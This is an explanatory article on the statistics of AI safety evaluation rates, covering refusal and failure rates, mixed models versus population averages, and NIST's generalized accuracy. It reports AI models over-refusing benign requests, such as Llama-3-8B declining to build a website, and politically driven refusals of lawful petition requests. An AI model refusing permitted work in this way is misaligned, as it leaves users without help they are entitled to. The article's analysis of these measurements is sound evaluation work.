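# Population-average and model-specific safety rates in AI evaluation reports

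## What a safety rate is and whose behaviour it describes

A safety rate is a percentage that sums up how an AI model behaved in a safety test. The best known is the refusal rate, the share of requests of a given kind that an AI model declines. Another is the failure rate, the share of trials in which the AI model does whatever the evaluation counts as unsafe, which researchers who attack AI models call the attack success rate. Developers report these figures in system cards, the documents they publish with a new release, and outside researchers publish them for twenty or so AI models at a time.

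A model-specific rate describes one named AI model under stated conditions. A population-average rate is the mean of the rates of all the AI models in a stated population. Suppose one AI model fails 1% of the time and another fails 41% of the time. Their average is 21%, so a buyer who relies on it will overestimate the first model's failure rate by 20 percentage points or underestimate the second's by the same amount.

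### The parts of a rate

Every rate is one count divided by another, and both counts depend on the evaluator's choices. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 gives a typical example. Anthropic, which developed the model, sent it harmful requests from 16 policy areas in seven languages, then divided the number of prompts where the response did not facilitate the harm by the total number of prompts. The result, which Anthropic calls the harmless response rate, was 94.67%.

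The numerator counts harmless responses, whether or not the AI model refused. A model that redirects the user to something safe has given a harmless response without refusing. A model can also refuse and still fail. In one test, Fable 5.1 declined to name an injection dose but then described how to make an injection safer, and the procedural detail counted against it. Anthropic deliberately grades this test conservatively to see more kinds of failure, and many of the responses it flagged actively discouraged drug use.

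A safety rate can change a great deal with the unit in its denominator, such as single requests or whole conversations. On suicide and self-harm, Fable 5.1 gave a harmless reply to 99.30% of single requests. When Anthropic counted whole conversations, and passed one only if the model behaved appropriately throughout, the rate was 60%, give or take 14 points. A long conversation offers more chances to slip, but that explains only a small part of the drop. If each reply were safe 99.3% of the time, independently of the others, a conversation of ten replies would still be safe throughout about 93% of the time. Most of the gap probably comes from the conversations themselves, in which a simulated user tries to steer the model towards harm, and from the separate rubric for grading them.

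Other evaluators count whole sessions of use, or tasks. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long practical jobs, the evaluators reported that Claude Fable 5 refused about 35% of tasks, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*. Readers can't work out from that figure what share of the model's individual responses were refusals.

A safety rate also depends on the prompt set. OpenAI built the main safety test in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) around conversations that its existing models were not yet handling well, and it warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic. A hard prompt set helps a developer see progress, but it is a poor guide to how often failures occur in ordinary use.

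A safety rate also depends on the grader, or judge, that decides which responses count as failures. The judge is usually another AI model. In *The Uncontrolled Variable* (2026), a study of AI models that take images as well as text, different judges gave attack success rates two to four times apart on the same stored responses. They disagreed mainly over whether half-finished code counted as a successful attack. The differences between test conditions had the same direction and roughly the same size under all three judges. So a comparison made with one judge may be sound even where the absolute percentage means little outside the study.

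The last part is the access path, the route by which a user reaches the AI model. It includes the system prompt (standing instructions that the operator places before the conversation), any filters, and any fallback AI model that takes over when a filter triggers. Fable 5.1 scored the 94.67% above on the API, the interface for programmers, with no system prompt. On the claude.ai website, with a near-final version of the site's system prompt, the same AI model scored 99.53%. The failure rate was therefore 5.33% on the API and 0.47% on the website, or about eleven times as high on the API.

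Two rates that differ in any of these parts may not measure the same thing, even when they share a name. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that many conclusions in the literature on attacks, about which system is safer or which attack works better, rest on apples-to-oranges comparisons or on measurements of low validity.

### When refusing is a fault

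An AI model that declined every request would have a perfect refusal rate on harmful prompts but would be useless, so evaluators also measure over-refusal, the share of harmless requests that a model declines. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (2025) lists benchmarks for this purpose, including XSTest and OR-Bench, which contain harmless prompts that look risky. A high refusal rate is good on harmful prompts and bad on harmless ones, so a refusal rate cannot be interpreted unless the report states which kind of prompt was used.

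*The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), an audit of 21 AI models, found almost no sign that strict models refuse more of everything. The correlation between over-refusal and harmful compliance (how often an AI model goes along with a harmful request) was −0.032. Over-refusal rates ranged from 0.26% to 40.70%. Llama-3-8B, for example, declined to build a website because the site would feature debatable content, a refusal that prevented no harm. With only 21 models, a moderate link in either direction could easily have produced a correlation near zero. Still, the audit gives no grounds for inferring one rate from the other.

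Within a single AI model, better handling of harmful prompts can still come with more refusals of benign ones. Fable 5.1 handled Anthropic's harmful prompts better on claude.ai than on the API, but it also refused slightly more of the benign ones (0.34%, compared with none on the API).

### Four questions

Suppose now that the evaluator has fixed all of these parts and published a failure rate. A reader might want it to answer any of four questions:

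1. How did this AI model do on these prompts?
2. How would this AI model do on similar prompts?
3. How do AI models do on average?
4. How would a release that nobody has tested do?

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), addresses the two questions about a single AI model. It covers accuracy, not safety, but the same logic applies. It uses "benchmark accuracy" for performance on the fixed list of test questions and "generalized accuracy" for performance across the wider universe of similar questions. The two estimates may be similar, but the range around generalized accuracy is wider. NIST's summary of the work, *New Report*, explains that this range has to allow for the choice of questions, since another evaluator drawing from the same universe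 would have picked different ones.

This is a practical worry for refusals. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* points out that most over-refusal benchmarks treat each prompt separately. They therefore cannot show whether a small rewording that keeps the meaning would switch an AI model from answering to refusing. Even an exact refusal rate on 500 fixed prompts can leave real doubt about how the model would respond to another prompt.

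An average over AI models needs a stated population and a set of weights. The 21% in the example weights the two AI models equally, so it describes the models rather than people's exposure to them. If nine in ten users were on the safer model, the average user would face a failure rate of 5% (nine-tenths of 1% plus one-tenth of 41%).

Forecasting the rate of an untested release is the hardest use of a published rate. With no other information, 21% might be a reasonable single guess for a third AI model from the same population. But the two known rates are 40 points apart, and the range given for the third model, called a prediction interval, has to be at least as wide as that gap suggests. A new release is also not a random draw, because its developer has usually seen where the last model failed and trained against those failures, perhaps making the new model worse in other ways.

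### The vocabulary of the statistics

A confidence interval is a range that expresses the uncertainty in an estimate. If evaluators repeated the whole test many times and computed a 95% interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true value. If an AI model fails 41 of 100 independent trials, the 95% interval for its failure rate is roughly 31% to 51%. With 410 failures in 1,000 trials, the interval narrows to 38% to 44%.

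More trials also narrow the interval around an average, but the narrower interval is easy to misread. With 1,000 trials for each of the two AI models, the 95% interval for their average runs from about 19.4% to 22.6%. This is a precise estimate of the average, but neither model's own rate falls within the interval. The interval also accounts only for random sampling variation, not for a bad grader or an odd prompt set.

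Statisticians who study rates usually work with odds rather than percentages. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. A failure rate of 1% is odds of 1 to 99, or about 0.01, and a failure rate of 41% is odds of 41 to 59, or about 0.69. Dividing the second by the first gives an odds ratio of about 69, although failure is only 41 times as likely. The odds ratio is close to the ratio of the percentages when failures are rare, but the gap widens as they become more common.

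The log-odds is the natural logarithm of the odds. It is −4.60 for the AI model that fails 1% of the time, −0.36 for the one that fails 41% of the time, and exactly zero for a rate of 50%. This scale is useful because it has no upper or lower limit. Adding ten percentage points to a rate of 95% gives an impossible 105%, but adding any number to a log-odds gives another valid log-odds, which converts back to a rate between 0% and 100%. An equation can therefore add up the effects of the AI model, the prompt and the language and always produce a possible rate.

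One such equation is the mixed model, which is a statistical model and not a type of AI model. It combines effects common to all the AI models with a random effect for each one, which measures how far that AI model departs from the centre of its group. In the example, the centre is −2.48, halfway between the two log-odds, and the random effects are −2.12 for the safer AI model and +2.12 for the other. A log-odds of −2.48 converts to a failure rate of about 8%, not 21%, because equal steps in log-odds are unequal steps in percentage points. The effects are called random because the equation treats them as draws from a distribution, usually a bell curve, and not because the AI models behave erratically. The spread of that distribution can itself be estimated, ideally from far more than two AI models. Prompts can also have random effects, which represent how hard each one is.

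### Where the distinction comes from

Biostatisticians faced this problem decades before anyone measured refusals. Many medical studies measure the same patient over several visits, and results from one patient tend to be more alike than results from different patients. In 1986 Kung-Yee Liang and Scott Zeger published generalised estimating equations (GEE), a method that estimates the average response in a population while allowing for this similarity. Mixed models allow for it by giving each patient a random effect. In 1988 Zeger, Liang and Paul Albert explained how the two kinds of answer differ, calling one population-averaged and the other subject-specific. *A Comparison of Cluster-Specific and Population-Averaged Approaches for Analyzing Correlated Binary Data* (Neuhaus, Kalbfleisch and Hauck, 1991) compares them for yes-or-no outcomes, such as refusals.

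The two answers can differ and both be correct. Suppose a disease flares up on 80% of visits for half the patients and on 20% of visits for the rest, and a drug cuts every patient's odds to a quarter. The first group's rate falls from 80% to 50%, and the second group's falls from 20% to about 6%. The average across all patients falls from 50% to 28%, which takes the odds from 1 to 0.39. The odds ratio is therefore 0.25 for each patient but 0.39 for the population. The population figure usually shows the weaker effect, as it does here. *Correcting for a Baseline Difference in Group Comparisons on a Binary Outcome* notes that the effects GEE estimates lie closer to zero, on the log-odds scale, than those from the corresponding mixed model.

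In an AI evaluation, the AI model corresponds to the patient and the prompts correspond to the visits. A company about to install one particular AI model is like a doctor treating one patient, and wants the model-specific rate. A regulator who wants to know whether a new safeguard has made AI models safer in general is more like a health ministry, and may reasonably want the population-average rate.

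## A worked calculation: the average over AI models and the rate of one model

A mixed model fitted to the results of many AI models can estimate the rate of one tested AI model, the average rate over a population of AI models, and the rate to expect from an untested one. All three come from the same equation, but they can differ several-fold. The example below uses invented numbers, and a reader can check most of them with a calculator.

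The simplest equation of this kind is the random-intercept logistic model:

logit(p_j) = b + u_j, where u_j follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance s²

Here p_j is the failure rate of AI model j, and logit(p_j) is the same rate expressed as log-odds. The intercept b is the centre of the population, u_j is AI model j's random effect, and s² is the between-model variance, with s the standard deviation. The logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−x)), converts a log-odds x back into a rate.

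Suppose that b is −4 and s is 2. (The RefusalBench comparison of 19 AI models reports real variances.) For simplicity, suppose also that all prompts are equally hard, so the AI models are the only source of variation.

### The typical AI model and the average

Setting u to zero gives the typical-model rate, which is 1/(1 + e^4), or 1.8%. This is the median rate, because half of the AI models have a positive random effect and so fail more often.

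The population-average rate needs the steps in a different order. One first converts every AI model's log-odds into a rate and only then takes the mean. For a large population the mean is an integral:

average = ∫ [1/(1 + e^(−(b + u)))] f(u) du

where f(u) is the height of the bell curve at u. The integral has no neat general solution, but it is easy to approximate. Cut the bell curve into slices one standard deviation wide, work out the failure rate in the middle of each slice, and weight it by the height of the curve there.

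| Standard deviations from the centre | Log-odds | Failure rate | Weight | Contribution to the average (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | −10 | 0.005% | 0.44% | 0.000 |
| −2 | −8 | 0.03% | 5.40% | 0.002 |
| −1 | −6 | 0.25% | 24.20% | 0.060 |
| 0 | −4 | 1.80% | 39.89% | 0.718 |
| +1 | −2 | 11.92% | 24.20% | 2.884 |
| +2 | 0 | 50.00% | 5.40% | 2.700 |
| +3 | +2 | 88.08% | 0.44% | 0.390 |
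| +4 | +4 | 98.20% | 0.01% | 0.013 |

With only eight slices, the contributions add up to 6.77%, which is correct to two decimal places. *Marginally Interpretable Generalized Linear Mixed Models* (Gory, Craigmile and MacEachern, 2016) quotes a rule by Pirjol that gives the integral exactly whenever b is a whole multiple of s². Here b equals −s², so the rule reduces to half of e^(−s²/2). With s² at 4, that is half of e^(−2), which is also 6.77%.

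So the average failure rate across AI models is nearly four times that of the typical model. This is because the four rows above the centre hold about 30% of the weight but contribute 6.0 of the 6.8 percentage points, as the last column of the table shows.

The cause is the shape of the logistic curve. An AI model at the centre fails 1.8% of the time. Lowering its log-odds by 2 reduces that rate to 0.25%, about 1.6 points better, while raising them by 2 increases it to 11.9%, 10.1 points worse. Random effects that cancel out on the log-odds scale therefore still raise the average failure rate above 1.8%.

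Gory and colleagues point out that the curve bends the other way above a rate of 50%. If the typical AI model refuses 98.2% of harmful requests and s is again 2, the population average is 93.2%. The average is closer to 50% than the typical rate is, unless the typical rate is exactly 50% or the AI models don't differ, in which case the two are equal.

A rate of 6.77% corresponds to a log-odds of −2.62, or 0.69 standard deviations above the centre. About a quarter of a normal distribution lies above that point, so only about that share of the AI models are worse than average. An evaluator who sent 1,000 prompts to each AI model should expect an average of about 68 failures per model. By the same equation, a buyer who picked one AI model at random would more likely than not see fewer than 20 failures in the same number of prompts.

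### Forecasting an untested AI model

A new AI model from the same population should have log-odds within 1.96 standard deviations of the centre in 95% of cases. That range is −4 ± 3.92, or −7.92 to −0.08. As a rate, this prediction interval runs from about 0.04% to 48%. More prompts would not narrow it, because its width comes from real differences between AI models.

It is also too optimistic, since it treats b and s as known. Suppose an evaluator had estimated them from 20 AI models, with enough prompts to measure each one's log-odds accurately. The standard interval for a new draw is then

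b ± t × s × √(1 + 1/J)

where J is the number of AI models and t is 2.09 for J = 20. The range widens to about 0.03% to 57%. The 95% confidence interval for the typical-model rate, from the same data, is only 0.7% to 4.5%. Anyone who read that second range as a forecast for the next release would be far too confident.

Twenty AI models may also be too few to estimate s well. In course notes on multilevel regression, Newsom (2024) says that the usual methods for fitting a logistic mixed model probably need at least 50 groups, and recommends 100 or more. In an AI evaluation the groups are the AI models, so sending each model ten thousand prompts would not make up for having too few models.

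Nor does anything in the equation allow for a developer that has trained its new release against the last one's failures.

### Partial pooling for a tested AI model

Suppose an evaluator has tested one more AI model on only ten prompts, and it failed two. Its raw failure rate is 20%, but rates that high are unusual in this population, and two failures in ten could easily be bad luck. Partial pooling combines the model's own result with what is known about the population.

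A good shortcut is a weighted average on the log-odds scale. The AI model's own log-odds (−1.39 for a rate of 20%) have weight np(1 − p) = 10 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 1.6, where n is the number of prompts and p is the raw rate. The population centre has weight 1/s² = 0.25. The weighted average is −1.74, which converts to a rate of 15%. The full calculation multiplies the probability of two failures in ten by the bell curve and integrates over u. It also gives 15%, with a 95% interval from about 2% to 39%.

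With 200 failures in 1,000 prompts, the raw rate is still 20%, but the AI model's own log-odds now have a weight of 160. The pooled estimate is 19.9%, and the group has almost no effect on it.

The shortcut doesn't work for an AI model with no observed failures, because its raw log-odds are minus infinity. The full calculation still works and gives a failure rate above zero, which is more believable than a rate of exactly zero.

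Partial pooling makes estimates more accurate on average across a group of AI models, but it makes an unsafe model with little data look safer than its raw results do. If the AI model in the example really does fail 20% of the time, the pooled estimate of 15% is too low. For that reason, a safety evaluator may want to publish the raw count alongside the pooled rate.

### What one safeguard does to both rates

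Suppose every developer adopts the same safeguard, and it lowers each AI model's log-odds of failure by 1. Each model's odds of failure then fall by a factor of e, about 2.7. The centre moves from −4 to −5, and the typical-model rate falls from 1.8% to 0.67%.

The population average falls from 6.8% to 3.2%. In odds, that is a drop from 0.073 to 0.033, a factor of about 2.2. As in the earlier drug example, this is smaller than the effect on each AI model, a factor of 2.7, because the AI models with the highest failure rates contribute the most to the average and their rates fall by a smaller proportion. Dividing the odds by 2.7 cuts a 50% failure rate only to 27%.

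The 1988 paper by Zeger, Liang and Albert also contains a shortcut for moving between the two scales. As Pavlou, Ambler and colleagues (2015), in *A note on obtaining correct marginal predictions from a random intercepts model*, present it, one divides each log-odds quantity in the mixed model by

√(1 + 0.346s²)

to get its population-average counterpart. With s at 2, the divisor is 1.54. The figure 0.346 is the square of 16√3/(15π), a constant that makes the logistic curve nearly match another S-shaped curve, the cumulative normal distribution. For that second curve, and normal random effects, a division of this kind is exact. For the logistic curve it works only as well as the two curves agree, and they agree best in the middle.

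| Centre b | Typical-model rate | Population average | Average from the shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 1.80% | 6.77% | 6.97% |
| −5 | 0.67% | 3.22% | 3.77% |
| −8 | 0.03% | 0.23% | 0.56% |

The shortcut is only slightly high at b = −4, but it gives more than twice the true average at b = −8. The large error at low failure rates matters because developers of well-protected AI models mostly report rates well under 1%.

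The shortcut is also wrong about effects in that region. It shrinks every effect by the same proportion, so the safeguard's odds factor of 2.7 becomes 1.9 regardless of where the centre lies. The true factor is 2.2 when b starts at −4 and 2.6 when b starts at −8. Gory and colleagues prove the general result that, as rates become extreme, the distance between the typical log-odds and the log-odds of the average approaches s²/2, which is 2 in this example. Once that distance is constant, any shift in one changes the other by the same amount.

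For rare failures, multiplying each AI model's odds of failure by the same factor multiplies the odds for the average by almost that factor. But the average rate is still much higher than the typical model's rate, about seven times as high at b = −8 and four times as high at b = −4.

### Setting the random effect to zero by mistake

Statistical software can easily compute a fitted mixed model's prediction with u set to zero. This prediction is the typical-model rate, but analysts often report it as the average. In the example, they would report 1.8% when the average is 6.8%.

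*Prediction in multilevel generalized linear models* (Skrondal and Rabe-Hesketh, 2009) distinguishes predictions for a hypothetical group, a new group drawn at random, and a group already in the data. In an AI evaluation, the groups are AI models. Setting u to zero gives the rate for a hypothetical AI model exactly at the centre of the distribution of u. Integrating over u gives the expected rate for an AI model drawn at random, and partial pooling estimates the rate for an AI model already in the data.

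Pavlou and colleagues measured how this mistake affects predictions in simulated medical data. They repeated an earlier simulation in which setting the random effects to zero had produced poor predictions. They generated 100 medical centres with about 32,500 patients, drew 20 centres and 1,000 patients from them, fitted a mixed model, and used it to predict outcomes in the remaining centres. They did this 100 times for each of four degrees of difference between centres.

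The main measure was the calibration slope, which is 1 when predicted risks are spread as widely as real ones and below 1 when the predictions are too extreme. With the random effects set to zero, the slope was 0.95 when centres differed least and 0.79 when they differed most. When centres differed most, the predicted risks were also too low on average. With the integral, the slope stayed between 0.97 and 0.98 throughout. GEE did equally well, and the square-root shortcut did about as well in a simulation where the outcomes were not rare.

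Even the largest difference in that simulation corresponds to an s of only about 1.2, compared with 2 for the invented AI models in this example. The error grows with s.

The analyst can fix this without calculus by drawing, say, 10,000 random effects from the fitted bell curve, adding each to b, converting every result to a rate, and taking the mean. Some applied researchers do this routinely. *Mothers with higher twinning propensity had lower fertility in pre-industrial Europe* averages every reported prediction over the fitted random effects, and explains that a prediction with the random effect set to zero would be biased.

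### GEE, mixed models and a hybrid

GEE avoids the problem by leaving out the random effects and estimating the average directly. In the example, GEE would estimate an intercept of −2.62, which is the log-odds of 6.77%, and a safeguard effect of −0.78. The corresponding mixed-model estimates are −4 and −1.

GEE is attractive because its estimate of the average stays sound even if the analyst is wrong about how the responses are correlated. But it doesn't describe how individual AI models vary, so it gives no pooled rate for a tested AI model and no prediction interval for a new one.

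In its simplest form, GEE weights every response equally, so an AI model with 5,000 responses has ten times the influence of one with 500. The result is an average over responses, which equals the average over AI models only if each model was tested equally often or the number of tests is unrelated to the failure rate.

Pavlou and colleagues note that GEE requires results to be missing for reasons unrelated to the outcomes, after accounting for the variables in the equation. A mixed model can also handle gaps that depend on the group's random effect. If evaluators stop early on AI models that are plainly failing, the unsafe AI models contribute fewer responses, and a GEE average of the unsafe-response rate will tend to be too low.

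A hybrid method keeps the random effects but writes the main equation for the average. Patrick Heagerty and Scott Zeger developed one version, and Gory and colleagues extend it as marginally interpretable mixed models. The method adds an adjustment to each log-odds so that the rates, averaged over AI models, exactly equal the rate given by the main equation. In the example, the main equation would contain −2.62 and the adjustment would be −1.38, which add up to the earlier centre of −4. After the safeguard, the figures would be −3.40 and −1.60. The analyst can read the population effect from the main equation and still make predictions for single AI models.

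The hybrid's drawback is that its random effect is harder to picture. In an ordinary mixed model, an AI model that is worse than the centre by 1 on the log-odds scale is worse by 1 on every kind of prompt. In the hybrid, the adjustment changes with the prompt's difficulty, so the same AI model's distance from the main equation changes too.

### Which rate comes first

Statisticians have argued for decades over whether equations for the average or for the individual are more basic. In 1998, J. K. Lindsey and P. Lambert favored equations for the individual, arguing that models of the average are seldom appropriate for repeated measurements in clinical trials because the average may not describe how any patient responds.

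Lee and Nelder (2004), in *Conditional and Marginal Models*, attribute much of the dispute to a failure to compare like with like, which makes the two kinds of coefficient appear to differ. They agree that the mixed model, which they call the conditional model, is fundamental, because an analyst can derive predictions for the average from it. The example supports them on this point, since both the 1.8% and the 6.8% were calculated from b and s, but nobody could recover the 1.8% from the 6.8% alone.

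The best argument on the other side is that the results can depend on assumptions the data may not be able to confirm. In *Marginalized Multilevel Models and Likelihood Inference*, Heagerty and Zeger (2000) warn that both the coefficients of a nonlinear mixed model and their interpretation can be highly sensitive to what the analyst assumes about the random effects. Nobody observes random effects directly, and analysts who assume they follow a bell curve usually do so for convenience.

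The size of the problem depends on how rare failures are. Suppose the AI models fall into two equal groups, one at u = −2 and one at u = +2, instead of following a bell curve. The centre is still −4 and the standard deviation still 2. The average is now 6.1% instead of 6.8%, a small difference. With the centre at −8, however, the two groups average 0.13%, while the bell curve gives 0.23%. An average derived from a mixed model is therefore least trustworthy for rare failures, because it then depends on a few bad AI models in the tail that the evaluator may never have tested.

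Gory and colleagues describe a stranger consequence of the same dependence. Kim and Kim proved in 2011 that an ordinary logistic mixed model can estimate the between-group variance from only one response per group, given enough groups. This is surprising because, with nothing to compare within a group, the data should contain no information about how much the groups differ. The estimate is based on the bend in the average, so it comes from the assumed shape of the curve. In the hybrid, the variance can't be estimated without repeated responses.

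The dispute is less pressing for AI evaluations than it was in medicine, because an evaluator can usually send the same prompts to every AI model thousands of times. Each AI model's rate is then known fairly well, and the plain mean of those rates is a good estimate of the average for the AI models tested. The mixed model is worth using when the data on some AI models are sparse, or when somebody wants a forecast for a new one. These are also the cases where the shape of the distribution matters most.

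### Equations without the gap

The typical rate and the population average have differed so far only because the conversion from log-odds to rates is curved. A linear probability model needs no conversion, since it adds effects directly in percentage points. Because the model is linear, random effects that average to zero leave the population average equal to the typical rate, and an effect changes both by the same amount.

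Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, asked AI models for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, such as organising a petition. Each request had three versions, which differed only in whether the names of the places and the government were Chinese, foreign or fictional. Four Chinese-developed AI models refused 86.1% of the requests about China and 24.0% of those about foreign countries.

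The linear probability model gave an effect of 62.2 percentage points, which did not change when the researchers added another term to the equation. The separate effects were 38 points for Doubao, 58 for Qwen3.8 Max, 74 for Kimi K2.6 and 79 for DeepSeek. The effect on the average rate is the mean of these four effects, which is also 62 points.

Odds ratios from the same experiment are much less stable. The raw rates imply an odds ratio of about 20 for the four AI models pooled, and between about 17 and 74 for each model separately. A logistic regression that also controlled for topic and request type gave 311, with a 95% interval from 129 to 752. Liu and colleagues attribute the size of that estimate to near-separation, meaning that the place names almost determine the answer in parts of the data. That is probably the main reason, but an odds ratio also tends to move away from 1 as a regression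 controls for more variables, just as the safeguard's factor was 2.7 within AI models and 2.2 across them.

To make their results easier to read, the researchers also report average adjusted predictions. To compute one, the analyst sets one feature to the same value in every row of the data (here, setting every request in China), predicts the chance of refusal for each row, and averages the predictions. The method also works for logistic equations, because it converts to rates before averaging. It averages only over the AI models in the data. To cover a wider population of models, the analyst must also average over the random effects.

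The published predictions are about 80% for China and 22% for the other settings. In an experiment this balanced, they should match the raw rates, which are 86% and 24%. The two predictions differ by 58 points, close to the 58.7-point gap the researchers found before they settled disagreements between their two AI graders, so the predictions may come from the earlier labels.

A linear equation can predict impossible rates. Doubao already refused 61% of the requests about foreign countries, so adding the average effect of 62 points would give a refusal rate of 123%. The equation also doesn't reduce the differences between AI models. With only four models, even the uncertainty of the average is hard to judge. Liu and colleagues used a resampling method because the usual formulas are unreliable with so few models.

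An analyst can instead give each AI model its own coefficient, as Pan and Xu did in *Political Censorship in Large Language Models Originating from China*. They put 145 political questions to each model and used a linear regression to compare refusal rates with GPT-3.5's. ChatGLM refused about 10 percentage points more often, one version of Ernie Bot about 32 points and BaiChuan about 60. A company choosing between ChatGLM and BaiChuan would learn little from the average of the three.

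## NIST's analysis of 22 AI models: deciding what a score generalises to

The worked calculation treated all prompts as equally hard, which left AI models as the only source of variation. Real test questions also vary in difficulty, so an evaluator has to decide whether a score describes only the questions in the test or a wider set of similar questions.

Keller and colleagues work through that decision in their February 2026 report for NIST, AI 800-3. They tested 22 AI models through APIs on three public benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (hard science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (general-knowledge questions in several languages). They also tried their methods on simulated data, where they knew the true accuracy. Two parts of NIST produced the report, the Information Technology Laboratory and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The second has a new name,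 according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*: the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

### Two kinds of accuracy

An AI model can answer the same question differently on different tries, so it has some probability p_i of answering question i correctly. Benchmark accuracy is the mean of these probabilities over the n questions in the benchmark, and generalized accuracy is the mean over every question that could have been included.

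The share of correct answers usually serves as the estimate of both. If the evaluator asks each question K times, the variance of that estimate is

for the listed questions: W/(nK)

for similar questions: V/n + W/(nK)

W is the average of p_i(1 − p_i) and measures how inconsistent the AI model is on a single question. V is the variance of p_i across questions. The standard error is the square root of the whole expression, and a 95% interval extends about two standard errors either side.

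Asking each question more times shrinks the term with W, but only adding questions can shrink V/n. That extra term makes the interval for generalized accuracy wider.

### The same choice for refusals

NIST's data measure accuracy, but the formulas work equally well with "refused" in place of "correct". Suppose an evaluator sends 100 harmful prompts to each of two AI models, repeating every prompt ten times, and each model refuses 800 of its 1,000 requests. Model A refuses the same 80 prompts every time and always answers the other 20. Model B has an 80% chance of refusing each prompt every time it is sent.

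| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| W (inconsistency within a prompt) | 0 | 0.16 |
| V (variation between prompts) | 0.16 | 0 |
| Refusal rate on these 100 prompts | 80%, exactly | 77.5% to 82.5% |
| Refusal rate on similar prompts | 72% to 88% | 77.5% to 82.5% |

The evaluator knows precisely what A does on this list, but much less about what it would do on another. For B the two intervals are the same, because every prompt is equally informative.

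If the evaluator had sent each prompt only once, A and B would have looked alike, with about 80 refusals each and a margin of about eight points. NIST calls this method the simple average. It divides the standard deviation of the results by √n, and the resulting interval is valid for generalized accuracy. The interval is too wide for benchmark accuracy, most obviously for a model like A, whose refusals on the list involve no chance.

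NIST compares the simple average with two other methods. The "regression-free" method also takes a plain mean, but over several tries per question, and calculates the uncertainty separately for each kind of accuracy. The third method is a generalized linear mixed model, a family that includes the logistic mixed models in the previous section. On GPQA-Diamond, all three methods gave similar estimates of generalized accuracy, but the simple average had the widest intervals and the mixed model had the narrowest.

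The difference between A and B also matters for safety, although their refusal rates are identical. Someone who sends B the same harmful prompt ten times has an 89% chance of getting at least one answer (1 − 0.8^10). Repeating a prompt doesn't help with A, so the chance stays at 20% for a prompt picked at random from the list. But anyone who finds one of A's 20 weak prompts will get an answer every time they use it.

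### Same average, different consistency

NIST found a milder version of this contrast in BIG-Bench Hard. A set of the tested AI models averaged roughly 83% on each of two tasks. "Penguins in a Table" consists of word problems about small tables of data, and "Formal Fallacies" asks whether a logical argument is valid. The models answered repeated questions more consistently on the penguin task than on the fallacies task, but their performance varied more from question to question.

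NIST obtained this result through variance decomposition, which splits the total variance into a part between questions and a part within them. For one AI model and a yes-or-no score, the average determines the total variance. At an average of 83%, the total is 0.83 × 0.17, or about 0.14, so if one part is larger, the other must be smaller. An evaluator with money for more testing should therefore favour repeated tries on the fallacies task and new questions on the penguins task.

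You can't see any of this in a plain accuracy figure. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) argues that evaluation reports should cover consistency separately. The researchers ran 14 AI models as agents, with five tries at each task. They point out that a developer can more easily fix an agent that always fails on the same identifiable tasks than one that fails on different tasks each time. They also found that reliability improved only marginally between early 2024 and late 2025, while accuracy rose steadily. These results are preliminary and come from few benchmarks, but they are a reason not to infer one from the other.

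### Comparing two AI models beyond the list

Some pairs of AI models in NIST's data may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Suppose the refusal example included another AI model, C, which is perfectly consistent like A but refuses 85 of the 100 prompts. On this list, C's refusal rate is five percentage points higher than A's, with no uncertainty.

Suppose C refuses ten prompts that A answers, A refuses five that C answers, and they agree on the other 85. The estimated difference for similar prompts is still five points, but its standard error is 3.8 points and its 95% interval runs from −2.5 to 12.5. On another 100 such prompts, A might well refuse more than C.

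Both findings are correct. If the 100 prompts are a complete list of things an AI model must never help with, the five-point difference is real and a buyer should care about it. If they are examples of a much larger class, as safety benchmark prompts usually are, the evaluator has no good evidence that C refuses more often across that class.

Even generalized accuracy applies only to questions of the same kind. Benchmark developers usually write their questions, and often discard the easy ones, rather than drawing them at random from a larger set. The "universe" is then the set of questions the same process would have produced if it had continued, which may look nothing like ordinary users' requests.

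### Averaging over questions and over AI models

Suppose that half of the 100 prompts concern weapons and half concern fraud, and that the refusal rates are these:

| | Weapons prompts | Fraud prompts | All prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 96% | 64% | 80% |
| B | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| C | 100% | 70% | 85% |
| Average of the three | 92% | 71% | 82% |

The last column shows each AI model's average over all prompts, and the bottom row shows the average over all AI models for each kind of prompt. Only the 82% in the corner averages over both prompts and models.

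Generalized accuracy belongs in the last column because NIST's definition extends an AI model's result to more questions, not to more AI models. As the worked calculation showed, adding prompts would not make up for having only three AI models. Testing 22 AI models instead of three would also not make 100 prompts a better sample of harmful requests.

The equation reflects the same separation. In a basic mixed model of this kind, the log-odds that AI model j answers question i correctly are

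logit(p_ij) = a_j + d_i

where a_j is the AI model's ability and d_i is a random effect for the question, positive for an easy question and negative for a hard one. NIST treats question difficulty as a random effect, and this is what lets a result extend beyond the listed questions. NIST also estimates an underlying capability for each AI model. In general, an analyst can enter capability as a fixed effect, a separate number for each AI model with no assumption about how those numbers are distributed, or as a random effect drawn from a population of AI models. Only the random effect supports a forecast for an untested AI model.

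Random question effects bring back the averaging problem from the worked calculation. If an AI model's log-odds of refusing are 2 on the typical prompt, and the prompts' effects have a standard deviation of 2, the model refuses the typical prompt 88% of the time, but its average refusal rate across prompts, which is the generalized rate, is only 77.5%.

The question effects also show which questions were hard for the 22 AI models. On GPQA-Diamond, chemistry questions were particularly hard. The question writers' difficulty labels were a poor guide to which questions were hard for the AI models, and NIST suggests that different questions may be hard for people and AI models or that the labels may be wrong. A safety evaluator could use the same kind of estimate to find a "harmful" prompt that nearly every AI model answers, which would mean either that the AI models share a weakness or that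 the prompt is harmless and should not be on the list.

### HiBayES and the pull of the group

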